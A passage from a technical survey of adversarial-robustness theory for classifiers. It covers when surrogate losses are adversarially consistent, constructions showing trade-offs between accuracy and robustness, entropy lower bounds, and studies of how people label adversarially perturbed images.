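| Model | Probability of the positive class, centre / elsewhere | Worst-case loss | Robust error |
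|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.731 / 0.269 | 1.313 | 1 |
| n = 10 | 0.525 / 0.475 | 0.744 | 1 |
| n = 100 | 0.5025 / 0.4975 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Score 0 everywhere | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 1/2 |

The failure has the same cause as in the earlier examples. The attacker can move a near-tie across the decision boundary with almost no divergence, and can do so at every input.

Conventions about ties caused confusion in earlier work. Meunier and colleagues point out that some papers counted a score of exactly zero as wrong for both classes. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because a score of zero minimises the loss when the two labels are equally likely but is always counted as wrong. The sequence in the table never outputs zero, so its failure does not depend on the convention.

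The failure occurs even if the score function cannot have an isolated spike. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) restricts the model to a chosen family of functions and looks for bounds on excess robust error in terms of excess surrogate loss. Zhong proves that for worst-case convex losses, no non-trivial bound holds for every distribution, under mild conditions that most families used in practice meet.

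### Losses that are adversarially consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition for adversarial consistency. Let C*(1/2) be the lowest average loss that any score can achieve on an input whose two labels are equally likely:

C*(1/2) = min over α of [ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ]

A continuous, non-negative, non-increasing loss φ that tends to zero for large scores is adversarially consistent if and only if C*(1/2) < φ(0). Here C*(1/2) is the minimum expected loss on a perfectly ambiguous input, or the limit if no score attains the minimum. The condition means that some nonzero score must give a strictly lower expected loss on such an input than a score of zero. All convex losses fail this condition because they have C*(1/2) = φ(0).

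The ordinary sigmoid loss, φ(α) = 1/(1 + e^α), is not convex, but it is also inconsistent because φ(α) and φ(−α) always average to 1/2. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) with τ > 0. With τ = 1, a score of zero gives a loss of 0.731, while a very large score of either sign gives a loss close to 0.5 when averaged over the two labels. They could not prove that the shifted loss was consistent, but its consistency follows from Frank and Niles-Weed's condition.

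The proof reverses the usual order, so that the attacker first moves each class's data by up to ε and the learner then chooses a classifier for the moved data. By a minimax theorem, the lowest worst-case loss equals the highest minimum loss that such an attacker can force. Any sequence of models that minimises the worst-case loss must therefore also minimise the ordinary loss on optimally attacked data. If C*(1/2) < φ(0), the scores on nearly all of that data eventually stay outside a fixed interval around zero. Small differences in score can then no longer produce large differences in error, as they did in the counterexample.

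For one such loss there is a simple quantitative bound. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for scores on the wrong side, falls in a straight line to 0 as the score rises from 0 to ρ, and stays there. It is never smaller than the error count, and Frank and Niles-Weed show that its lowest worst-case value equals the lowest robust error. It follows that:

excess robust error ≤ excess worst-case ρ-margin loss

The ρ-margin loss is harder to optimise because it is flat for every wrong score, so its gradient gives no direction for correcting a mistake. Zhong derives smooth adversarial losses that have their own guarantees, and reports higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every setting tested. This result shows that theory-guided losses can work well, but not that inconsistency causes TRADES's lower accuracy.

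### When convex losses still work

Consistency must hold for every distribution, so one counterexample disproves it. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls the earlier counterexample "a single, atypical distribution" and asks instead which distributions cause convex losses to fail.

The answer depends on the adversarial Bayes classifiers, which are the classifiers with the lowest possible robust error. Frank treats two of them as equivalent if every classifier between them is also optimal. A classifier is between two others if it agrees with both wherever they agree. If the data has a probability density, a loss with C*(1/2) = φ(0) that is consistent without an attacker stays consistent under attack exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent. In the counterexample, "always positive" and "always negative"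 are both optimal, with a robust error of 1/2. Classifiers that mix the two labels lie between them but have a robust error of 1, so the condition fails.

Frank gives two examples with one-dimensional Gaussian data. If the classes have the same mean but different variances, convex losses work at every perturbation radius ε. If they have the same variance but different means, convex losses work only when ε is less than half the distance between the means. At half the distance, an attacker can shift the two classes onto each other, making both labels equally likely for every input.

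Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, turns these results into rates. Suppose that on optimally attacked data the more probable class always has a probability of at least 1/2 + α. Then:

excess robust error ≤ 2.618 / [φ(0) − C*(1/2 − α)] · excess worst-case surrogate loss

C*(1/2 − α) is the lowest average loss when the labels have probabilities 1/2 + α and 1/2 − α. For the logistic loss, the denominator is again the divergence for a tie, given in the first table. The multiplier is about 20 if the attacked probabilities are (0.75, 0.25) and about 520 if they are (0.55, 0.45), and it grows without bound as they approach a tie. Frank notes that the constant 2.618 may not be the best possible.

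Frank proves a slower bound for the case where some attacked inputs come arbitrarily close to a tie but almost none reach one. The bound depends on how much of the data lies near a tie. In the equal-variance Gaussian example, it gets worse as ε approaches half the distance between the means and fails when ε equals that value.

These conditions are hard to check on real data because they concern the attacked distribution. A dataset can have a clear majority label at every original input and still violate the uniqueness condition once an attacker moves the inputs. Frank's method for finding all adversarial Bayes classifiers works only in one dimension, so nobody can use it to verify uniqueness for a dataset of photographs. Finding a general method for higher dimensions remains an open problem.

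The problem is simpler when some classifier has zero robust error, which may be true of many image benchmarks. Meunier and colleagues prove that every margin loss that is consistent without an attacker is then also consistent with one. For the logistic loss, the multiplier is then only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Such a classifier exists if the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, or if labels are certain and the true label is constant across each ball, since the true labelling then has zero robust error. Anyone who accepts the last two assumptions for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has no reason to blame inconsistency for the roughly 26% of test images on which the leaderboard's top model fails under attack. Under those assumptions, the minimum worst-case cross-entropy is zero and the ln 2 bound holds for ten classes as well as for two, so a model that minimised this loss better would also make fewer errors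 under attack.

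## Whether the best possible classifier must trade accuracy for robustness

A learner that knows the data distribution exactly and can use any function as a classifier loses no accuracy to small datasets, small networks or imperfect optimisers. If the most accurate classifier is still not the most robust one, the cause must be the data, the perturbation ball or the definition of robustness. Several theorists have constructed distributions where this happens. They all measure robustness against the label of the original input, and measuring it against the true label of the perturbed input instead removes the conflict.

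### Strong and weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give the best-known construction. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of d + 1 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, the first feature predicts the label well. Each of the others is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d, so if η = 3/√d, its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

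The attacker may change every number by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 when d = 10,000. That is too little to change the sign of x₁, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this problem. If its accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

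For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof needs only two numbers. Let α be the classifier's error rate when x₁ points to the true label, and β its error rate when x₁ points the wrong way, both without an attack and averaged over the two labels. Then:

error rate = pα + (1 − p)β

robust accuracy ≤ pβ + (1 − p)α

The second line holds because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. An input whose x₁ matched its label now looks like an opposite-class input whose x₁ does not match. The classifier outputs the original label only if it would misclassify such an input, which happens with probability β. The same reasoning gives α for the remaining inputs. Since p is at least 1/2, the second line is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. The bound is tight, because a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with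 or without the attack.

The reference label here is y, the label drawn for the original input. The same classifiers can instead be scored against the true label at x', which is the more probable label given the perturbed features. x₁ adds or subtracts about 2.9 from the log-odds of y, while the weak features add 18 on average before the attack and subtract 18 on average after it. The attack therefore changes the true label for nearly every input. The Bayes classifier changes its answer to match, so its error-region risk is zero. The classifier that uses only x₁ has an error-region risk of about 99%, because an attacker can almost always shift the weak features until they outweigh x₁.

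Even such small changes could alter the true label, because the theorem applies to every classifier, including a person who labels inputs. Anyone who agrees with y on 99% of the original inputs must give a different answer after the attack on at least 80% of them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their construction assumes no classifier is both robust and very accurate. They add that even if one exists for photographs, networks may still rely on fragile features. That claim is about the classifiers that training produces, so it does not show that the trade-off is inherent.

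### Alternating stripes and a second two-point example

Labels are slightly uncertain in the construction above, but Zhang and colleagues give an example where they are certain. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier makes no errors without an attacker, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 1/2 with or without an attacker.

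No classifier has a robust error below 1/2. Each point x in a negative stripe has a counterpart x + ε in the positive stripe next to it. The attacker can move both points to their midpoint, where any output is wrong for one of them. As the weight on robustness grows, the classifier that minimizes the TRADES objective moves from the Bayes classifier towards the constant one.

The original label is again the reference. If the true label at x' replaces it, the Bayes classifier's risk falls from 1 to 0. The constant classifier's risk rises from 1/2 to 1, because an attacker can always reach a negative stripe.

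A two-point example shows the same reversal and lets us compare error counts with divergences. Let a and b be equally likely and lie in each other's balls, as before, but let the true probability of class 1 be 0.9 at a and 0.4 at b. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 at a and class 0 at b. Its accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. Its corrupted-instance robust accuracy is 0, because an attacker who knows the label can always move the input to the point where the classifier predicts the other class. A classifier that always predicts class 1 has an accuracy of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, which an attacker cannot reduce.

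For the divergences, the true labelling is compared with a model that outputs 0.65 everywhere. This is the best constant because it is the mean of 0.9 and 0.4.

| Score | Bayes classifier / true labelling | Always class 1 / constant 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted-instance robust accuracy | 0 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted-instance KL risk, in nats | 0.651 | 0.148 |
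| Error-region risk | 0 | 1 |
| SCORE, in nats | 0 | 0.168 |

The constant scores better when the reference label comes from the original point, and the truth scores better when it comes from the perturbed point, whether the score counts errors or measures a divergence. The choice of reference label therefore creates the trade-off here. In the earlier pair, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, by contrast, both points had the same hard label and smoothing did not reduce accuracy.

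### Gaussian classes

Examples with stripes as narrow as the attack radius, or with points that swap places, may seem contrived. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies a standard textbook problem instead. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and perturbations have a maximum Euclidean length ε.

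Along the line joining the two class means, let the means be +μ and −μ and the standard deviation 1. Let π be the share of inputs in the positive class and q = ln[(1 − π)/π]. A classifier that answers "positive" above a threshold is optimal both with and without an attacker, but the best thresholds differ:

Bayes threshold = q/(2μ)

robust threshold = q/(2(μ − ε))

An attacker does best by shifting each class towards the other by ε, so the learner must separate two classes with means ±(μ − ε). These overlap more than the originals, which makes the input less informative and the class frequencies more important. The formula requires ε to be less than μ, half the distance between the original means.

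If the classes are equally common, q and both thresholds are zero, so there is no trade-off. This holds even though the true hard label changes inside every ball that crosses the boundary. Scoring against the original input's label therefore makes a trade-off possible but does not guarantee one.

With unequal classes, there is always a conflict. Dobriban and colleagues use μ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 as an example, for which the formulas give:

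| | Bayes threshold (0.693) | Robust threshold (1.386) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Corrupted-instance robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 21.2% |

The last row counts the more probable class at the perturbed point as the correct one. The robust threshold gives the wrong class everywhere between 0.693 and 1.386, and 21.2% of inputs lie within 0.5 of that interval.

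Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, including a deep network, some threshold on this line has at least as high standard and robust accuracy. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when its border moves outward by ε. More data or a richer model therefore can't remove the conflict. With three classes, the change can be abrupt. If the means are −μ, 0 and μ and the middle class has 30% of the data, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle class.

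Unequal spreads produce a trade-off even when the classes are equally common. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses a formula for the best linear weights in this case. If the features are independent, the Bayes classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier instead uses mean/(variance + τ), where τ grows with the radius, so it relies less on features that are precise but easy to shift.

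Suppose two features have means 1 and 0.3 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1, and the attack radius is 0.3. The Bayes weights are 1 and 30, which give 99.9% accuracy without an attack and 62% under one. Here τ is about 0.127, and the robust weights are about 0.89 and 2.19, which give 95% accuracy without an attack and 82% under one. This example is a smooth version of the conflict between strong and weak features. The Bayes classifier again has no error-region risk.

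Kumano shows that training can reach this optimum with a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind current language models. To classify an input from a new task, the transformer uses N labelled, unperturbed examples of that task without updating its parameters. If it has enough layers and was adversarially trained on T related tasks, its robust error on the new task exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order 1/√T + 1/N. Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the variance is the same in every direction that helps to separate the classes. The loss of clean accuracy also persists with unlimited data.

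Kumano's experiments on photographs show the same pattern. On two-class tasks from the Caltech-256 image collection, adversarial training raised a six-layer transformer's robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered its clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Nobody knows the best possible classifier for these photographs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop was avoidable.

### When every ball has a single hard label

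With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, too much smoothing need not reduce accuracy if the hard label stays the same within each ball. Pang and colleagues assume that the label does stay the same, but they attribute the trade-off partly to the smoothing that corrupted-instance KL risk encourages.

Suppose there are two classes and every point in the ball around a data point x has the same hard label as x. Suppose also that the true probability of the hard label is at least 1/2 + m at every data point, for some margin m > 0. Then raising any model's probability for the hard label to 1/2 + m wherever that probability is lower cannot increase the model's corrupted-instance KL risk.

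1. Let x' be a point where the prediction changes. Every data point x that the attacker can move to x' has the same hard label as x', and its true probability t is at least 1/2 + m.
2. As a function of the predicted probability q, the divergence KL(t||q) has the derivative (q − t)/[q(1 − q)], which is negative when q is below t. Raising q to 1/2 + m therefore lowers the divergence for every such x.
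3. No divergence has increased at any point of any ball. The maximum in each ball, and the average of these maxima, can't have increased either.

The changed model picks the correct hard label throughout every ball, so it has the same accuracy as the Bayes classifier and no corrupted-instance risk against the hard labels. The margin prevents ties by keeping true probabilities at least a fixed distance from 1/2. Without it, there might be no fixed value above 1/2 that is safe for every data point.

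The same change works for the objective Mądry and colleagues originally wrote, where the attacker sees the label before attacking. Within a ball, this objective depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities the model gives the hard label. If the highest is at least 1/2 + m, the change raises only the lowest, which reduces the loss. If both are below 1/2 + m, the model becomes constant there and closer to the truth. The change can't increase the TRADES loss either, because raising two predictions to the same minimum never moves them further apart.

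Minimising the risk never requires a wrong answer, but a model with minimal risk can still give one. If the wrong answer is at a point that is never the worst one in any ball, it does not increase the risk.

Too much smoothing distorts the probabilities, which matters to anyone who acts on them. Suppose a clinic asks for a second opinion whenever a model's confidence is below 70%. If the model outputs 75% for both a case that should be at 90% and one that should be at 60%, the clinic won't ask for a second opinion on the latter. If accuracy falls as well, there must be a further cause, such as limited data, a limited model, a poorly minimised loss, or balls in which the hard label changes.

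### The label information an attacker can erase

For log loss, there is an exact limit on what any model can achieve against an attacker. Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, prove that:

lowest worst-case cross-entropy = highest H(Y|X') that an attacker can force

The conditional entropy H(Y|X') is the average uncertainty about the original label Y that remains after seeing the perturbed input X'. If the attacker commits to a strategy in advance, the best model outputs the probability of each label given X' under that strategy, and its loss equals H(Y|X'). By the theorem, a single model can guarantee the same loss against every allowed strategy.

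In the earlier example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, an attacker who moves every input to b raises the entropy from 0.499 to 0.562 nats. The difference of 0.063 is all the information that the input carried about the label. With 0.9 and 0.4, the entropy without an attack is also 0.499, because probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same entropy. But the label probabilities at the two points now differ more, so the attack erases more information and raises the entropy by 0.148 to 0.647. These increases equal the lowest possible corrupted-instance KL risks in the two examples.

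The theorem has several conditions:

- The inputs and labels come from finite sets. A second version allows continuous inputs, with a somewhat broader notion of a model and with limits that may be approached but not reached.
- The model may be any conditional distribution, so the result is only a lower bound for a particular network.
- The set of joint distributions that the attacker can produce is closed and convex. This allows attackers to randomise, and it covers both a fixed radius and a limit on the average distance.

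Wang and colleagues use a small example to show why it matters whether the attacker can randomise. The inputs 0, 2 and 4 are equally likely, each has a different label, and the attacker may move an input by up to 1. If the attacker moves 0 to 1, 4 to 3, and 2 to either 1 or 3 with equal probability, the entropy of the label given the moved input is 0.637 nats. An attacker who must always move 2 to the same point can raise it to only 0.462 nats.

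The three-point example also shows that robustness can be limited without a trade-off against accuracy. A model can give the correct label with certainty at 0, 2 and 4, and divide its probability between labels only at 1 and 3. It then has the lowest possible worst-case loss, 0.637, and no loss on unperturbed inputs. Perturbed inputs never coincide with genuine ones in this example, so robustness adds no loss on clean data, although Wang and colleagues call that added loss "fundamentally unavoidable". In the two-point examples, a perturbed a is identical to a genuine b, so the model must give both the same prediction.

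In general, a model with the lowest worst-case loss has a clean loss between H(Y|X) and the highest H(Y|X') that an attacker can force. Robustness therefore raises clean log loss by at most the information the attacker can erase. In Wang and colleagues' example, with five inputs and five labels, H(Y|X) is about 0.34 nats. A model designed for a very strong attacker ignores the input, so its loss is about 1.6 nats with or without an attack.

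The theorem also extends the result on hard labels to more than two classes, if the attacker chooses x' without seeing the label. At each x' that the optimal attacker chooses, the best prediction is a weighted mean of the true class probabilities at the inputs the attacker moves there. If all of these inputs have the same most probable class, so does the mean.

Someone who wants the limit for an actual dataset can use a method from Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*. For two classes, they draw a "conflict graph" with one node for each labelled example and a line between any two examples with different labels and overlapping balls. If two examples u and v conflict, an attacker can move both to the same point, where the probabilities of their labels add up to 1. The lower bound is therefore the solution of:

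minimise −Σ p_v ln q_v, subject to q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair

Here p_v is the example's share of the data, and q_v is the lowest probability that the model assigns to the example's correct label anywhere in the example's ball, so it can't exceed 1. The problem is convex, and some model achieves the solution. In the example with 0.9 and 0.4, every class 1 example conflicts with every class 0 example, so the best values of q_v are 0.65 and 0.35, and the bound is again 0.647.

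Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that adversarial training came close to the lowest possible cross-entropy, though the gap grew at larger radii. The gap was much larger for the error count, so the surrogate loss explains only part of the problem. The bound is computed for the examples in the sample, and a larger sample creates more conflicts, so the bound from a small sample tends to be too low for the full distribution.

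The best probabilities can also be derived exactly for two equally common Gaussian classes. With means ±1, standard deviation 1 and an attack radius of 0.5, the most robust model reports half the true log-odds. At an input of 1, the true probability of the positive class is 0.88, but the most robust model outputs 0.73. This model makes the same decisions as one that reports the true probabilities, because both have their boundary at zero. Here corrupted-instance training distorts the probabilities without reducing accuracy, even though the hard label changes within some balls.

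### How far robustness moves the decision boundary

These examples show that the most robust boundary can differ from the Bayes boundary, but not how large the difference usually is. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, give a general answer for two classes and unrestricted classifiers. They consider classifiers that minimise corrupted-instance error against sampled labels, and bound the distance between the regions where these classifiers and the Bayes classifier predict the positive class:

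distance ≤ C · ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

distance ≤ C · √ε if it may have corners

The constant C depends on the data but not on ε. The distance is the largest gap between the two regions within a bounded part of the input space. The theorem requires continuous class densities that change at a limited rate near the boundary. The difference between the densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which rules out a wide zone where the classes are almost equally likely.

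Morris and colleagues give simple examples to show that these rates are probably the best possible. Suppose the positive region is a wedge with a sharp tip. Rounding off the tip over a length r shortens the boundary, which exposes fewer inputs to attack and reduces the robust error by order ε·r. It also misclassifies inputs near the tip, which adds error of order r³. These two effects balance when r is of order √ε. If the region is a disc, the best robust classifier shrinks the disc's radius by order ε.

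The effect on accuracy can be even smaller. Near the Bayes boundary both classes are almost equally likely, so predicting the less likely one raises the probability of error only slightly. If the boundary moves by order ε, the affected strip has a width of order ε and the average increase in error probability within it is also of order ε, so the loss of accuracy is of order ε². In the unequal Gaussian example, the loss is 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and about 0.04 points at ε = 0.1.

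This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and let the radius ε shrink, while Tsipras and colleagues choose ε large enough to reverse every weak feature. The stripes example also falls outside the result of Morris and colleagues, since the stripes get narrower as ε shrinks and the distribution therefore changes. The proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about linear classifiers and argue that flexible classifiers escape such conflicts.

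The result is hard to apply to photographs because the constant is unknown and can grow with the number of input dimensions, d. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but it requires roughly ε^(−kd) examples, with k between 1.5 and 3. For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 examples in two dimensions and 10^6144 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

### When attackers really do corrupt inputs

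Every population-level conflict above disappears under error-region risk or SCORE. The trade-off remains for a user who has to recover the original input's label, which is the goal that Diochnos and colleagues attach to corrupted-instance risk. Changing the definition doesn't help that user because, as with the smudged cheque, the attacker has destroyed information the user wanted.

In the example with 0.9 and 0.4, the task itself makes accuracy and robustness conflict. If the attacker moves every input to b, no classifier can predict the original input's label more than 65% of the time. The Bayes classifier has a SCORE of zero, but it is right only 35% of the time against this attack and never right against an attacker who also sees the label.

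Which classifier is better depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share s of inputs face an attacker who sees the label. In this example, the Bayes classifier is correct on a fraction 0.75(1 − s) of inputs and the constant classifier on 65%, so the Bayes classifier is better when s is below about 13%. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, averaging the weak features is better than relying on x₁ only if fewer than about 5% of inputs are attacked. In the unequal Gaussian example, the Bayes threshold is better unless more than half of inputs are attacked.

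## How often true labels change inside the perturbation ball, and definitions that adapt to it

Using the perturbed input's true label instead of the original input's affects error counts only where the hard label changes inside the perturbation ball, but it can affect divergences wherever the label probabilities shift. Its practical effect therefore depends on how often each kind of change happens within the radii that researchers use.

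### Distances between differently labelled images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of ImageNet's classes.

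| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Smallest distance between training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the attack radius, so balls of that radius around differently labelled images do not overlap.

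Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust if it assigns each input x' to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart and x' is within r of an image x, then x' is at most r from x's class and at least r from any other. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in these datasets. They acknowledge that the measurements cover only samples, and that the full distribution may contain closer pairs.

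The measurements rule out a genuine image of another class inside the ball, but they don't establish the true label of x', which is usually not a genuine image. L∞ distance is also a poor guide to appearance. A distance of 0.212 means that the largest difference between corresponding pixel values is 54 on a scale of 0 to 255, and two nearly identical photographs can differ by that much at one pixel.

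### People's labels for attacked images

Asking people what they see is more direct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using the CIFAR-10 model that leads RobustBench. Under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

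By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the hard label seems to have changed. The other 440 or so showed no clear object, which is evidence that the label probabilities changed, but not that another class became the most probable.

The count could be too high or too low. The model's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack, and some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognise from the start. The attack also targeted the model, not people. An attack aimed at human perception might change the label in many more balls, including those around the 7,371 images that the model got right and nobody relabelled. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that three people from the same team are a small sample.

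Their data also give a rough lower bound on C, Pang and colleagues' measure of how far the true labelling varies within a ball. People gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, at least 21 percentage points less than for the clean versions. If people's answers represent the true probabilities, the original label's probability fell by at least 0.21 on average across 26.3% of the test set. The ℓ1 distance between the clean and attacked label distributions is at least twice that drop, so C is at least 2 × 0.21 × 0.263 ≈ 0.11. The upper bound on the ℓ1 version of SCORE, R + C, is therefore at least 0.11 for this dataset.

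If people would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that the accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data. They take the agreement between the two figures as a sign that the attack makes perfect robustness impossible. But the human figure depends on images built to fool one model, so the two may agree by chance.

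It also doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues. A classifier that recovers the original label of every attacked test image can exist, because the balls don't overlap. It would have to call some pictures horses that most people see as another animal, and those answers would be wrong if judged by what the attacked pictures show.

More recent evidence at 8/255 is only qualitative. The 2025 paper *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* tested attacks on a classifier for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. It reports that successful attacks "not infrequently" also changed what people saw, for example from a house to a road or from the sea to a mountain.

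### Changes that people notice and robust models miss

An attacker normally looks for a point where the model's answer changes and the true label does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did the reverse, altering MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit but the model would not change its answer. They then had 40 people label the results. One of the models was proven to keep its predictions constant within the ball. It agreed with people on 63% of the images when a program made the alterations, and on 12% when a person guided them.

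The radius in that test was 0.4, four times the MNIST radius in the table above. It is also more than half the smallest distance between differently labelled training digits, so some balls would overlap even by Yang and colleagues' measure. The result is strong evidence that predictions proved constant within a ball can still be wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens at smaller radii. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that large perturbations that leave the model's label unchanged had not yet been studied with the standard methods for comparing people with models.

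*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that robust networks classify images as people do, and so that researchers could use one to supply the missing labels inside the ball. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers would confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgments for each picture. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while the four classifiers did so between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

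The classifiers' average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given person. The more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The experiment shows that robust models' class boundaries differ from people's. It doesn't measure how often a small perturbation crosses a human boundary, because the pictures did not come from perturbation balls.

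### Uncertain labels on ordinary images

CIFAR-10H contains labels from about 50 people for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, cite it as evidence that labels are uncertain, because people disagreed on more than a third of the images. Some of this disagreement may be carelessness. If each of 50 people mislabelled a random 1% of images, about 39% of images would receive at least one wrong label even if none were ambiguous.

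CIFAR-10H also allows comparisons between different photographs, but not between a photograph and its perturbed versions. The paradox about corrupted-instance KL risk requires that label probabilities are not always 0 or 1 and that they vary within a perturbation ball. CIFAR-10H supports the first requirement but can't provide evidence for the second.

### Limits on certified accuracy from Bayes error

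Zhang and Sun argue that uncertain labels limit certified robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which someone can prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the ball. Their derivation has three steps:

1. Training for robustness copies each label to the whole ball around its input. Done for the entire distribution, this blurs the density of each class by averaging it over the ball.
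2. Blurring can raise the Bayes error but never lower it, because the maximum of several averages is at most the average of the maxima.
3. On the blurred distribution, every input whose ball crosses the boundary between the most probable classes counts as a failure. Elsewhere, the failure rate is the probability of the less likely labels. The limit is 1 minus the total.

The clearest test uses Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with known densities. At a radius of 0.15, blurring raises its Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, and the formula gives an upper bound of 85.72% on certified accuracy. A network trained for certified robustness reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius, the bound is 67.49%. The best published method reached 62.84% in 2023.

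Nobody knows the class densities of CIFAR-10, so Zhang and Sun estimate them with a kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps largely determines how much the estimated classes overlap. Yang and colleagues found no overlap between the images themselves at this radius, so with narrow enough bumps the estimated classes would not overlap either, and the limit would be 100%. The 67.49% figure therefore depends as much on the density estimate as on the images.

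There is also a problem with the formula. It starts from inputs that the blurring has already moved and then requires a constant label in a further ball around each of them, so it counts the perturbation twice. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3, and the attack radius is 0.4. A classifier with its boundary at 1.5 is right throughout every ball, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The formula gives a limit of 97.5%. It is consistent with this that RobustBench's top model has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, above the supposed limit for a ball a quarter as wide. (That comparison alone would not settle the matter, since attacks can miss successful perturbations.)

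Zhang and Sun derive a stricter limit by requiring the prediction to match every label that could occur at any point in the ball, so a single uncertain point causes failure. The blurred photograph with a 0.8 probability of "cat" would count as a complete failure, whereas the usual measure counts it as wrong 20% of the time. This requirement reduced the certified accuracy of the Moons network from 84.24% to almost zero. Zhang and Sun suggest that such drops may call for a different definition of robustness.

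Their follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), relaxes the definition by letting the prediction change on a small share of the ball. They prove that the upper limit on robust accuracy rises with the tolerated share. The relaxed definition suits random noise better than an attacker, who can choose a point from the tolerated share every time.

### Choosing a radius from the data

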